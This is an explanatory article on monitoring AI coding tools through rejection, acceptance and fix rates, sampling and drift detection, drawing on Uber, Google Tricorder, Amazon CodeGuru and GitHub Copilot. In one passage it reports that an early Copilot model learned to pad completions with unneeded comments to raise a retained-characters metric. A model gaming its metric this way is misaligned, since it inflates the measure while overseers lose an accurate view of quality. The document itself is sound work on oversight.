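# Monitoring AI Outputs by Sampling and Rejection Rates

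## What teams measure, and why they do not check everything

Monitoring by sampling and rejection rates is a way to supervise an AI system that produces too many outputs for people to check individually. The team running the system tracks how often users reject its outputs, checks a sample directly, and investigates when either measure changes. Uber's code reviewer, uReview, is a typical case. It leaves around 25,000 comments a week on code changes that Uber's engineers propose, according to Will Bond and Ameya Ketkar's talk in AI Engineer's *Building uReview* (2026). A wrong comment usually does little harm, because an engineer can dismiss it in seconds or, after following it, can usually change the code back before it reaches a customer.

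### The price of a full check

Uber's code reviewers are short of time. In 2024 an engineer there got a first review within three hours. By 2026 the wait had grown to nine, as pull requests (proposed code changes) became larger and more numerous. Anyone assigned to check uReview, Uber's AI code reviewer, would come from the same pool of reviewers. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), Uber's own account of the system, estimates that a second human looking for the same kinds of problems would need ten minutes per commit (a saved set of changes). For a week's commits that is about 1,500 hours, the full-time work of nearly 39 developers. Uber presents the figure as time saved, but it is also roughly the time needed to check uReview, because a person has to redo the review to find out whether uReview missed something.

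Let *c* be the time it takes to check one output, *p* the probability that the output is faulty, and *L* the time lost when a faulty one gets through. Checking saves at most *p* × *L* per output on average, so checking everything is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *c* is Uber's ten minutes and one output in ten is faulty, a fault has to waste more than 100 minutes to justify the full check, but a bad comment that an engineer dismisses wastes perhaps one minute. Suggestions that appear while a programmer types take even less time to ignore. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), programmers accepted only 22% of the suggestions from Meta's CodeCompose, an early tool of this kind.

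Checking everything becomes worthwhile when *L* is large. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, deliberately damaged correct answers to study how feedback helps repair them. In one example, the correct answer gives a database command for deleting inactive accounts. The damaged version omits the WHERE clause, which restricts the command to those accounts. It reads just as smoothly but deletes every user in the table. Suppose only one output in 10,000 had a fault like that. At ten minutes a check, checking everything would save time overall if each fault caused a loss of more than 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours of work. A company that loses its customer table without a good backup can easily lose more.

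The inequality also doesn't account for whether an action can be reversed. A rejection rate records errors that have already reached users, and it takes a fair number of them to change it. That is acceptable for a clumsy comment, but when nobody can reverse the action, the first error already does the harm. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by AI agents such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in one sample.

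It therefore makes more sense to do the calculation for each class of output than for all traffic together. Uber similarly varies its review with the risk and complexity of a change, and it wants security and compliance reviews to run on every change. The recipient matters too, because a person may ignore a poor comment that a coding agent would act on. In the AI Engineer talk, Bond described how an agent can act on a poor comment from uReview, ask for another review and then have to reverse its own work.

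### What users leave behind

Most of what a team knows about a system like uReview comes from people using it. Some of this is explicit feedback, which users give deliberately. Engineers at Uber can mark each comment "Useful" or "Not Useful", and Copilot code review, the equivalent product from the code-hosting platform GitHub, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The rest is implicit feedback, which the team infers from behaviour. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a measure of whether developers resolve a flagged issue before they merge the change. Uber runs uReview five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if none of those runs produces a similar one. It uses five runs because a language model's answers vary, and a single run might miss a problem that is still there.

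Clicks are direct evidence, but they are few. Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers mark 75% of the comments as useful, which can only mean 75% of rated comments. A year later Ketkar put the share of comments that get any feedback at about 10%. If both figures held at once, and all the feedback were ratings, a week's 25,000 comments would bring in 2,500 ratings, some 625 of them negative. The rejection rate would be 25% of the comments rated, or 2.5% of the comments shown. Both rates would be correct, but neither would show what engineers thought of the other 22,500 comments, which they may have agreed with or never read.

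Behaviour covers much more of the traffic. Uber's engineers address around 67% of uReview's comments, and almost three quarters of those about high-severity issues. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that 38.70% of comments from Atlassian's tool lead to a change in the code. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two products, because they come from different codebases and the companies may count differently. An addressed comment also isn't necessarily correct. An engineer may comply just to get the change through, or rewrite the passage for an unrelated reason, and in both cases the comment may not reappear in uReview's five reruns.

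Studies of code completion define rejection differently. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) divides cancelled completions by completions shown, and counts a cancellation only when the programmer presses escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, not when they keep typing. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students, any action other than accepting is a rejection. The same work would give a higher rejection rate under the second definition. That study also includes deliberately wrong lines of code among the suggestions, and a student who accepts one fails an attention check. The check would be pointless if people accepted only code they had read and understood, which is a good reason not to treat acceptance as proof of correctness.

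In chat, the evidence is often the user's next message. In an example from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a user who replies to a plot by asking for a y-axis label implies that the plot fell short. But a complaint does not always mean the answer was faulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints by whether they should apply to every future user with the same question, and only 47.9% did. Much of the remainder was personal taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A rejection rate based on such messages would count many good answers as failures. Complaints can still help a model correct errors. In tests with planted errors, a small model fixed 77.9% of them when given a simulated complaint and 42.7% without one.

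### Outputs drawn for examination

A team can also select outputs for review and have a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs) decide whether they were right. Human review is expensive. At Uber's ten minutes per commit, reviewing a random sample of 200 commits a week would take about 33 hours, close to one full-time job. The review covers outputs that nobody reacted to and can catch faults that users accepted without noticing, but it reveals little about rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear in such a sample about one week in fifty.

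How a team draws its sample affects which faults it can find. Uber keeps a benchmark of commits with known problems, labelled by people, and uses it to measure how many of uReview's comments are right and how many of the known problems uReview finds. Engineers can run the benchmark before they release a new version, when there is no user feedback yet. But the benchmark is fixed, so its score will not reflect a change in the sort of code engineers write, whereas a random sample of this week's traffic will. A sample made up only of outputs that users complained about leaves out every fault that users missed.

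### Drift and its causes

Teams keep measuring after release because of drift, a change over time in how well a system's outputs serve their purpose. Tests before release mostly take place under controlled conditions, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST.

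A coding agent may do better or worse when people give it different tasks, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat from the middle of the month. One explanation Anthropic offers for the drop is that people returned from the holidays and switched from hobby projects to tightly defined work tasks.

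The standard of correctness can also change while the inputs stay the same. When GitHub began building Copilot code review in 2024, it aimed for thoroughness. It now wants comments that help developers move a change forward quickly, and it prefers no comment to an unhelpful one. The tool makes no comment in 29% of reviews. A trivial style comment that could have been considered good in 2024 would now be considered unhelpful, even on the same code.

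A company can also change the system. A more advanced reasoning model raised positive feedback on Copilot code review by 6%, though reviews took 16% longer. Redesigning the software around the model so that Copilot could fetch context from the rest of the codebase raised positive feedback by 8.1%.

It is harder to say whether a change in users counts as drift. People with around ten sessions of Claude Code behind them interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Suppose a team used interruptions as its rejection rate and had only experienced users, and then an equal number of newcomers joined and took as many turns each. The rate would fall from 9% to 7%, and the tool would seem to have improved. Such growth is plausible, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The change is drift if the newcomers need explanations that the experienced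 users could do without, because the outputs then serve their purpose less well. Only the measurement has changed if the outputs suit both groups equally well.

A change in the rate could come from any of these causes. A team can use a control limit, the value beyond which chance is no longer a good explanation, to detect that something has changed, but it still has to find out what. GitHub could credit its gains to particular changes because it had made those changes itself. Anthropic had new users, harder tasks and a product that improved daily, all at the same time, and it says it can measure only the net result.

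A steady rejection rate is weak evidence that quality has not changed. Suggestions may get worse just as less demanding users arrive, and the two effects may cancel out. A single rate for all traffic can also hide a change in a small part of it. Claude Code turn times show a similar effect, although they don't measure quality. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds during months in which the longest turns nearly doubled in length.

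### How much monitoring is indirect

Published work on monitoring relies mostly on indirect measures, because the correct answer often arrives late or never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are not; most of the latter are websites for monitoring tools. The sources rely on proxies such as error rates, response times, scores from automatic graders and statistical distances between this week's data and an earlier reference set. Fifteen sources report late or missing answers as a problem, and eight offer some remedy, usually more proxies.

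Shifts in a system's inputs and outputs are among the properties most often monitored in the review's 94 sources. The least monitored is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Only two sources describe monitoring it, and both deal with conventional machine learning rather than systems that generate text or code. GitHub's new idea of a good code review is an example of concept drift, because the right comment has changed even though the submitted code and the generated comments can look the same as before.

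The count of two probably makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it is, because the review lists predictive performance (accuracy against true outcomes) as a separate property, and many sources track it. A team that tracks accuracy will see concept drift as a fall in accuracy, even if it calls the problem something else. But measuring accuracy this way requires true outcomes. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, whereas someone has to judge most code comments and chat replies.

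There is also little evidence on how well the monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or an approach, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. Naveed and colleagues recommend that teams pair their proxies with direct checks on a sample, and that the sample include cases no monitor flagged, because the failures the proxy misses will be among them. The questions Rao and colleagues list as unsettled include how often to monitor and how much of the checking can run without a person to validate it.

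## Google's Tricorder: fixed limits on a developer rejection rate

Google has one of the longer records of this kind of monitoring in live production. Since July 2013 it has run Tricorder, a static analysis platform, which examines code for likely faults without running it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes how the platform worked in 2014. It monitored conventional checkers, which apply rules that programmers wrote, rather than language models. But Google had much the same problem as Uber has with uReview. The checkers produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, and only two or three people maintained the platform.

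### Four links and two limits

At Google, a second engineer reviews each change before it joins the shared codebase. Tricorder runs its checkers (about 30 in 2014) on the proposed change and posts their findings in the review as comments on the code. Each comment has up to four links. Clicking NOT USEFUL rejects the finding and offers a form for reporting a bug to the checker's maintainers. Only the reviewer can click PLEASE FIX, to ask the author to deal with the problem. If the checker proposes a correction, PREVIEW FIX displays it, and the author can insert it with APPLY FIX.

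Google uses the clicks to compute a "not-useful rate" for each checker:

NOT USEFUL / (NOT USEFUL + PLEASE FIX + APPLY FIX)

This rejection rate counts only clicks, so it leaves out every finding that nobody clicked on. It can also count one finding twice if the reviewer asks for a fix and the author then applies it.

A checker with a rejection rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its writer has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch it off immediately. In practice, the Tricorder team usually worked with the writer first, and it worried less about a temporary rise in the rate for a checker that few developers saw. According to a follow-up article, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), the first author originally chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", but it suited developers and matched the cutoff at other companies. The stated policy was stricter by then,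 and the team disabled any checker above 10% until its writer improved it. It rarely had to disable one permanently.

The limits apply to each checker separately, which matters because the overall rate is not very informative. In late 2014, the weekly rate across all checkers was typically around 5%, or under 4% without the checkers on probation. Those checkers had far higher rates but received too few clicks to change the overall rate much. One style checker, Linter, produced roughly 85% of all findings, so a smaller checker could have become useless without anyone noticing it in the overall rate.

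### Whose false positive

In research on static analysis, a false positive is a report of a fault that isn't there. Sadowski and colleagues prefer to count "effective false positives", which are reports that a developer chooses not to act on. This count includes correct reports that developers choose not to act on and excludes incorrect reports that they do act on.

A chapter on static analysis in Google's 2020 book on software engineering gives an example of a wrong report that developers welcome. One Java checker flags the command `contains` when it is used on a hash table, a structure that stores values under keys. It does so because `contains` searches the values, and programmers often mean to search the keys. The report is wrong if the programmer did want to search the values. But if she then switches to the equivalent command `containsValue` because it is easier to read, the report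 has improved the code, and Google doesn't count it against the checker.

Developers also rejected correct findings from another checker, which flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepts only the placeholder `%s`, but programmers used other placeholders, counted as many of them as there were arguments, and concluded that the checker had miscounted. About once a week somebody reported the checker as broken, a problem that a reviewer grading the findings for correctness would have missed. The reports stopped after the team changed the message to state that only `%s` works.

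Google had practical reasons for judging findings by how developers responded to them. Its managers typically don't require engineers to use static analysis, and engineers can ignore most findings in a code review. In a companywide clean-up week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an earlier tool, FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs were not important enough to fix.

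This definition gives no credit for finding more bugs. A checker's author can lower its rate by restricting it to the most obvious cases, and the formula doesn't count the bugs it then misses. Other companies, such as the Chinese technology company Tencent, accept many false warnings so that their tools overlook as few bugs as possible. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that 328 of 433 warnings at Tencent were false, or 76%, and put the share above 90% after allowing for cases with incomplete code. The 76% is a share of warnings that were wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with Tricorder's share of clicks, but Google would be unlikely to keep a checker like that.

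Before releasing a new checker, Google runs it on existing code and has people examine a statistically sound sample of the results. Developers should feel that at least 90% of the findings point to an actual issue. Google then gives some checkers to a small group of volunteers before releasing them to everyone else.

### The DocComments episode

DocComments checks the documentation in Java code for errors. It started on probation, and its developer worked to get the rejection rate under 10%. In week 24 of 2014 a bug got into the checker, and NOT USEFUL clicks rose sharply. The developer used the click logs and users' bug reports to trace the problem, and released a fix in week 33.

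The bug reports helped with diagnosis because Tricorder automatically fills in the finding's details and the user can add a reason. Users filed a report for 10% to 60% of their NOT USEFUL clicks, depending on the checker. For one checker, 75% of the bug reports from Tricorder came from people misreading the message, a fault a writer can fix in minutes.

Nine weeks is a long time for a faulty checker to stay in use. At its average of 1,121 findings a day, DocComments would have produced about 70,000 in that period, though reviewers would have seen only some of them, because by default Tricorder shows most findings only on lines the author changed. Sadowski and colleagues do not say how much of the nine weeks passed before anyone noticed the bug. Since the clicks rose sharply, most of the time probably went on diagnosing the bug, fixing it and releasing the fix. It is also unclear whether the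 10% limit made much difference, because the developer had already been on probation and had good reason to be watching the numbers.

### How often a good checker reaches 10%

A fixed limit applies regardless of the number of ratings, so a good checker with few ratings can reach it by chance. Suppose a checker has a true not-useful rate of 5%, and developers rate 20 of its findings a week. Two NOT USEFUL clicks in a week give a rate of 10%, which is enough for probation. If the ratings are independent, the probability of no such clicks in a week is 0.95²⁰, or 0.358, and the probability of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 0.377. That leaves 0.264 for two or more, so the checker reaches 10% in about 26% of weeks, or some 14 weeks a year.

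Some of Google's checkers had volumes in this range. Formatter, which finds errors in Java's text-formatting instructions, averaged six findings a day. Over 2014, 561 people clicked PLEASE FIX on its findings at least once and 35 clicked NOT USEFUL. That makes at least 596 clicks, or about 11 a week, and the true total may not have been much higher.

With 200 ratings a week, the same good checker would reach 10% in only about one week in 400. When ratings are few, a bad checker can also stay below the limit by chance. With a true rate of 15% and 20 ratings a week, it would stay below 10% in about 18% of weeks. The 25% limit is much less sensitive to chance. With 20 ratings a week, the good checker would exceed it only with at least six NOT USEFUL clicks, which would happen about once in 3,000 weeks.

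Real clicks are probably less independent than this. One irritated engineer can reject five findings in an afternoon, which makes false alarms more common. Google avoided much of the problem by using discretion, since probation only required the checker's writer to show progress. A company that automatically switched off every checker at a 10% rejection rate would keep losing good ones. It could combine four weeks of ratings before applying the limit, which would reduce false alarms in this example to about 5% of checks but make the rule slower to react. A control limit addresses the problem more directly because it accounts for the number of ratings.

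### What the clicks leave out

On an average day in 2014, developers clicked PLEASE FIX on 716 findings and NOT USEFUL on 48, which together make up 0.8% of the 93,000 findings. Most of the others never appeared in a review because they were on unchanged lines. Google could not measure how many findings anyone saw, so it could not compute a rejection rate among findings shown.

Google's definition treats a finding that a developer reads and ignores as an effective false positive, but its formula doesn't count it. The 2020 book puts Tricorder's overall effective false-positive rate just below 5%. In January 2018, Tricorder received 250 NOT USEFUL clicks a day and somewhat more than 5,000 PLEASE FIX clicks, which gives a similar rate of just under 4.8%. Including the roughly 3,000 fixes a day that authors applied, as the 2015 formula does, lowers the rate to 3.0%. The published figure therefore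 seems to be based on clicks alone, and the share of all findings that led to no action could be much higher.

Sadowski and colleagues give four reasons why clicks are an imperfect measure of quality:

- Many developers fix a problem before the reviewer sees it, so there are too few PLEASE FIX clicks.
- Many make the correction in their own editor, so there are too few APPLY FIX clicks.
- Developers may ignore a finding they don't intend to fix, and click NOT USEFUL only if they feel strongly about it.
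- Some click NOT USEFUL by accident.

The first two make a checker look worse than it is, because they leave successes out of the denominator. The third makes it look better. These errors may not cancel out, and they may not be equally large for every checker. A checker whose findings are trivial to correct will have more of its successes go uncounted than one whose findings need discussion. Sadowski and colleagues still consider clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", and their most successful checkers have rates between 0% and 3%. Annoyance is narrower than quality, but it had made developers abandon earlier tools.

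Even users' annoyance goes unrecorded if they can hide the results that annoy them. Google used to let developers hide the results of particular checkers. A C++ checker was also running on Objective-C files, where it was useless, and the developers working on those files had hidden its results. When Google removed the setting, developers immediately complained, and the team discovered the fault.

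Google now applies the 10% guideline to language models too. In its Auto-Diagnose tool, a Gemini model reads the logs of a failed integration test (a test of several software components working together) and explains the failure. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports 224,782 runs and 517 clicks, a response rate of 0.23%. Of the clicks, 436 were "Please fix", 51 "Helpful" and 30 "Not helpful". The rejection rate among clicks is 30/517, or 5.8%, which is within the guideline.

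That result depends heavily on what "Please fix" means. An author has to resolve a failing test before submitting the change, so a reviewer might click "Please fix" under the diagnosis just to get the test repaired. Ziftci and colleagues expect reviewers to use a separate button on the test result for that, and to click the one under the diagnosis only when they want the author to use the diagnosis. Without the "Please fix" clicks, the rejection rate is 30/81, or 37%.

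Three experts reviewed 71 randomly selected failures and judged 64 of the diagnoses (about 90%) accurate, which favours the lower figure. Ziftci and colleagues attribute the poorer score from users to people reporting bad experiences more readily than good ones. A comparison with Google's other tools supports this. Auto-Diagnose ranked 14th of 370 by the share of "Helpful" among "Helpful" and "Not helpful" clicks, with only 63%. If nearly all the established tools do worse than that, a 10% limit on this version of the rate would put almost all of them on probation, so the limit only makes sense with the formula Google designed it for.

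### Amazon's objection to the fix rate

The usual alternative to clicks is implicit feedback. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) finds that recent industrial studies of language-model reviewers mostly judge a comment by the developer's response or the code changes that follow. For example, developers are estimated to resolve around 40% of the comments from Google's AutoCommenter.

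*Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* (Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) questions such measures, based on Amazon's experience with CodeGuru Reviewer, a static analysis tool that comments on code changes much as Tricorder does. Amazon counted a rule as fixed in a code review if the rule produced recommendations on an earlier version of the change and none on the version that the developer merged. The fix rate is the share of reviews in which this happened.

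Luo and colleagues agree that the fix rate identifies bad rules. If developers keep ignoring a recommendation, either it is wrong or they can't act on it. But they object to using the fix rate to measure a rule's long-term value, because it favours rules that are easy to follow. A developer can usually delete a password from the code on the spot. Replacing a weak encryption method may take months, because other programs have to switch at the same time. A developer who leaves the old method in place but chooses a strong one for the next project has learned something from the rule. However, the fix rate for the first project will be low, and the second project will not appear in the figures.

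Their remedy is to count true negatives, which they define as changes that contain code relevant to a rule but don't trigger it, such as a call to the encryption function with a secure method. Code that never uses encryption doesn't count. A true negative shows only that the developer followed the pattern the rule accepts, and the code may still be wrong in other ways.

The experiment covered five rules that Amazon then used only internally. For each rule, Luo and colleagues found the developers who had received at least one recommendation, then followed their later code reviews for up to 12 months. They kept the merged reviews that contained relevant code and sorted them into fixed, not fixed and true negative.

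One rule tells developers to close file streams, which can crash a program if too many stay open. Of 246 developers, 142 (58%) fixed the problem in the first review. Only 62 of the 246 went on to a second review with relevant code. In 48 of those reviews (77%) the code already complied, in four the developer fixed it after a recommendation, and in ten the problem remained. The fix rate among reviews with a recommendation had dropped to four out of 14, or 29%. Fourteen reviews are too few for a precise rate, but they illustrate how the rate falls as developers who agree with a rule stop triggering it and those who disagree make up more of the remaining data.

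Luo and colleagues also calculated the share of developers with at least three relevant reviews who left the problem in place in half or more of the reviews after their first. The table shows this share beside the share of negative comments in the feedback on each rule.

| What the rule asks for | Negative share of feedback | Developers who mostly did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Close file streams | 15% | 19% |
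| Handle failures in batches of database operations | 25% | 28% |
| State which types of web request a function accepts | 10% | 38% |
| Handle failures in batches of queued messages | 18% | 46% |
| Name the expected owner of a storage location | 38% | 81% |

Both measures put the storage rule last but otherwise rank the rules differently. The rule about web requests has the best feedback but comes third on compliance. The database rule has somewhat worse feedback than the message-queue rule, yet developers adopt it more often. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers take database failures more seriously, and that those who accept the rule stop receiving recommendations and so stop giving feedback. If Amazon had applied Google's limits to the feedback, only the web-request rule would have escaped probation, with 9.6% negative feedback. This feedback is less exact than Google's clicks because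 it consists of written comments that a language model sorted into positive and negative with just over 80% accuracy.

The evidence that developers learned from the rules is weaker than it looks. Every developer entered the sample just after breaking the rule. Someone who forgets to close a stream in three out of ten relevant changes, and never learns, would still follow the rule in 70% of relevant changes after the first recommendation. Data from before that recommendation would help separate learning from ordinary variation, but the experiment starts at that point. Luo and colleagues call their support for the new measure partial. They had no control over which rules or developers they studied, and do not present any of the results as statistically significant.

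Tricorder provides some independent evidence that developers learn from a checker. After Google began showing developers a check for one redundant piece of C++ code, the number of instances in the whole codebase fell dramatically, because programmers stopped writing it and also cleaned up old code. This kind of learning can raise a checker's not-useful rate. Suppose developers click on 100 findings, 95 times to get them fixed and five times to reject them, for a rate of 5%. If developers learn the rule and 60 of the findings they would have fixed no longer occur, the same five rejections are out of 40 clicks. The rate rises to 12.5%, and the checker goes on probation because developers learned from it.

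Counting true negatives would reveal that improvement, but it requires a list of the code to which a rule applies. CodeGuru's rules provide this list because each specifies the functions it covers. Luo and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use even for a familiar error such as dividing by zero. It would be harder still for a language model that may comment on anything in a change, because nobody has defined in advance where it should find a problem.

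## GitHub Copilot: what an acceptance rate does and does not track

Tricorder's rejection rate covers only the findings that someone clicked on. For Copilot, its AI programming assistant, GitHub can compute an acceptance rate over every code suggestion shown, because the editor records whether the programmer accepts each one. In early 2022, GitHub researchers investigated how closely that rate matched developers' own views of Copilot.

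### From suggestion to kept code

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot in their everyday work. They matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records. The survey asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 12 statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers averaged each person's answers to score perceived productivity.

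Copilot records each opportunity, a point in the code where a suggestion might be appropriate, and shows a suggestion at about one opportunity in seven. It also records whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. If so, it checks the accepted text after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes, and records whether the text is unchanged or "mostly unchanged", meaning that the edits amount to less than a third of it.

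Over the four weeks, Copilot showed the average respondent 1,872 suggestions, of which the respondent accepted 504, or 27%. The table shows what happened to those 504 and how two kinds of rate correlate with perceived productivity. One kind divides the count by all suggestions shown, and the other by accepted suggestions only. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

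| What happened to the suggestion | Average count per user | Correlation, per suggestion shown | Correlation, per suggestion accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 504 | 0.24 | – |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 434 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

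The plain acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive developers felt than any other measure in the study, but the correlation was only 0.24. Squaring that gives 0.058, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive developers felt.

### Why acceptance beat persistence

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that persistence (the share of accepted suggestions that stay in the code) was not a better measure than acceptance rate, since a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it wastes time on both reading and deleting. Their explanation is that people often use a suggestion as a template. A rough draft that the programmer rewrites may save more work than a correct but obvious line, yet persistence counts only the obvious line as a success. Changes made after a few minutes may also be unrelated to the suggestion, because the programmer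 has moved on to another idea.

Persistence also correlates less well because it ignores every suggestion that the programmer turned down. A developer who accepts five suggestions out of 100 and keeps four has a persistence rate of 80%, while one who accepts 40 and keeps 20 has a rate of 50%, although Copilot has given the second developer five times as much lasting code. Dividing the surviving suggestions by all those shown corrects for this and restores most of the correlation. The share of shown suggestions that are still mostly unchanged after ten minutes has a correlation of 0.22, nearly as high as that of the acceptance rate.

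### What the opinions leave out

None of these figures measure whether the code was correct. Only one of the 12 statements concerns code quality, and it measures whether developers think they write better code with Copilot, which they can be wrong about. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. It also cites a study of experienced open-source developers who believed that AI tools sped them up, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks. If an acceptance rate follows developers' opinions, it could have been high in both cases.

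The study also compared different developers over the same few weeks, while Copilot ran on a single fixed model. The correlation therefore shows that developers who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive with Copilot, but not whether the rate falls when the model gets worse, which a team watching for drift needs to know. The researchers later wrote that the rate typically rises when GitHub improves the model or its prompts, so it probably also falls when the model gets worse.

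Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring, such as comparing small successive changes to the model. They advise against relying on it after a significant change in how Copilot operates, and give an example of how such a change could inflate it. GitHub could cut every suggestion in half and offer the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. At a rate of 27%, programmers would accept 27 out of 100 first halves. If they then accepted all 27 second halves, the rate would rise to 54 out of 127, or 43%, even though the accepted code would be the same.

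### A rate that moves while the model stays the same

The acceptance rate went up and down every week even though Copilot didn't change. Among users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a later model. If that is a relative increase, it would have raised 21.2% to 23.7%, which is close to the weekend rate, so a team that compared a Wednesday afternoon with a Sunday could have mistaken the weekly pattern for the effect of a new model.

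The acceptance rate is higher at weekends mostly because different people are programming, and perhaps because they are working on personal projects where code is easier to suggest. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether people are simply more relaxed at weekends by predicting acceptance from both the time of the suggestion and the user's habits. The day itself made a difference of less than half a percentage point, whereas the developers who worked most exclusively on weekdays had an estimated rate about 3.5 points lower than those who did so least. When people who usually worked on weekdays did work at a weekend, they accepted fewer suggestions than usual.

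Acceptance is also higher in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, and less experienced developers accept more suggestions. A company that hires many new graduates or starts a large Python project can therefore expect its acceptance rate to rise even if Copilot does not improve.

A change in users can also hide a real decline. Suppose novices accept 35% of suggestions and experts 25%, and each group sees half of all suggestions, so that the overall rate is 30%. Then the model gets worse. Both groups' rates fall by two points, to 33% and 23%, while novices come to see 70% of the suggestions. The overall rate is now

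0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 23% = 23.1% + 6.9% = 30%

The tool has become worse for both groups, but the overall acceptance rate is still 30%. The larger share of novices alone would have raised it to 32%, and the fall in quality offset that increase.

To find the decline, the team can compute each group's rate and combine the two in their original proportions: 0.5 × 33% + 0.5 × 23% = 28%. This works only if the team knows who belongs to which group. Copilot can detect a file's language, but GitHub had to ask about experience in its survey. A team without a survey would need a substitute, such as how long someone has used the tool. The makeup of each group can also change. If more of the novices start writing TypeScript, their rate may fall for that reason alone.

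GitHub now tells customers to use trends in the acceptance rate to judge whether developers trust Copilot's output. In its documentation, for example, GitHub interprets a rising acceptance rate with a steady number of daily users as a sign of growing trust and value. But the same pattern would appear if novices replaced experts who stopped using Copilot.

### Counting the characters that stay

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. It later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. It now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the suggested text that programmers accept and then keep. The model with the 12% higher acceptance rate raised this measure by 20%.

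Persistence, which did badly in the 2022 study, was a share of accepted suggestions. GitHub's newer measure, retained text, counts how much text survives, so a developer who accepts hardly anything can't score well on it. It probably doesn't track perceived productivity any better than the acceptance rate does, since the nearest measure in the 2022 study, accepted characters per hour, had a correlation of only 0.16 with perceived productivity. Its advantage is that some tricks for raising the score no longer work. For instance, splitting every suggestion in two doesn't change the number of retained characters.

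A model can raise a measure based on character count by writing wordier code. While GitHub was training a new Copilot model, an early version learned to write longer completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to penalise the unnecessary ones.

GitHub checks several measures together and releases a model only after an A/B test, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. The test also controls for differences in user mix, since both models serve the same sort of people at the same hours. After the release, everyone has the new model, so if the acceptance rate later falls, GitHub no longer has a comparison group it can use to tell whether the users or the model changed.

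### When an agent submits a whole change

Measuring an acceptance rate requires a clear moment when someone accepts a suggestion. In chat, that moment is somewhat arbitrary because GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance but does not count copying the same code with Ctrl+C. With coding agents, there may be no such moment. Copilot's agent edits several files in succession without asking the programmer to accept each edit, so GitHub counts the lines it adds and deletes but does not include them in the lines suggested. The acceptance rate therefore covers a smaller share of a company's AI-written code as the company relies more on agents.

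Many agents submit their work as a pull request, which a project's maintainers can merge into the codebase or close. Maintainers often close pull requests for reasons other than problems with the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied 9,799 agent pull requests that people had reviewed in popular open-source projects. Maintainers had closed 3,620 of them (37%) without merging. The researchers read a sample of 353 of these and found clear signs of failure by the agent, such as failing tests, in only 126 (36%). Maintainers had closed another 110 for workflow reasons, such as duplicate changes or long inactivity. The other 117 contained no evidence of why they were closed.

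Counting only clear failures can change how agents compare. Projects closed 46% of the pull requests from Devin, an agent made by Cognition, and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex. But clear failures made up 24% of Devin's closed pull requests in the sample, against 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two rates gives clear failures in about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. If every unexplained closure was also a failure, the figures rise to 25% and 24%. The samples are too small to rank the agents, but most of the gap in closure rates seems to come from how projects handled the pull requests.

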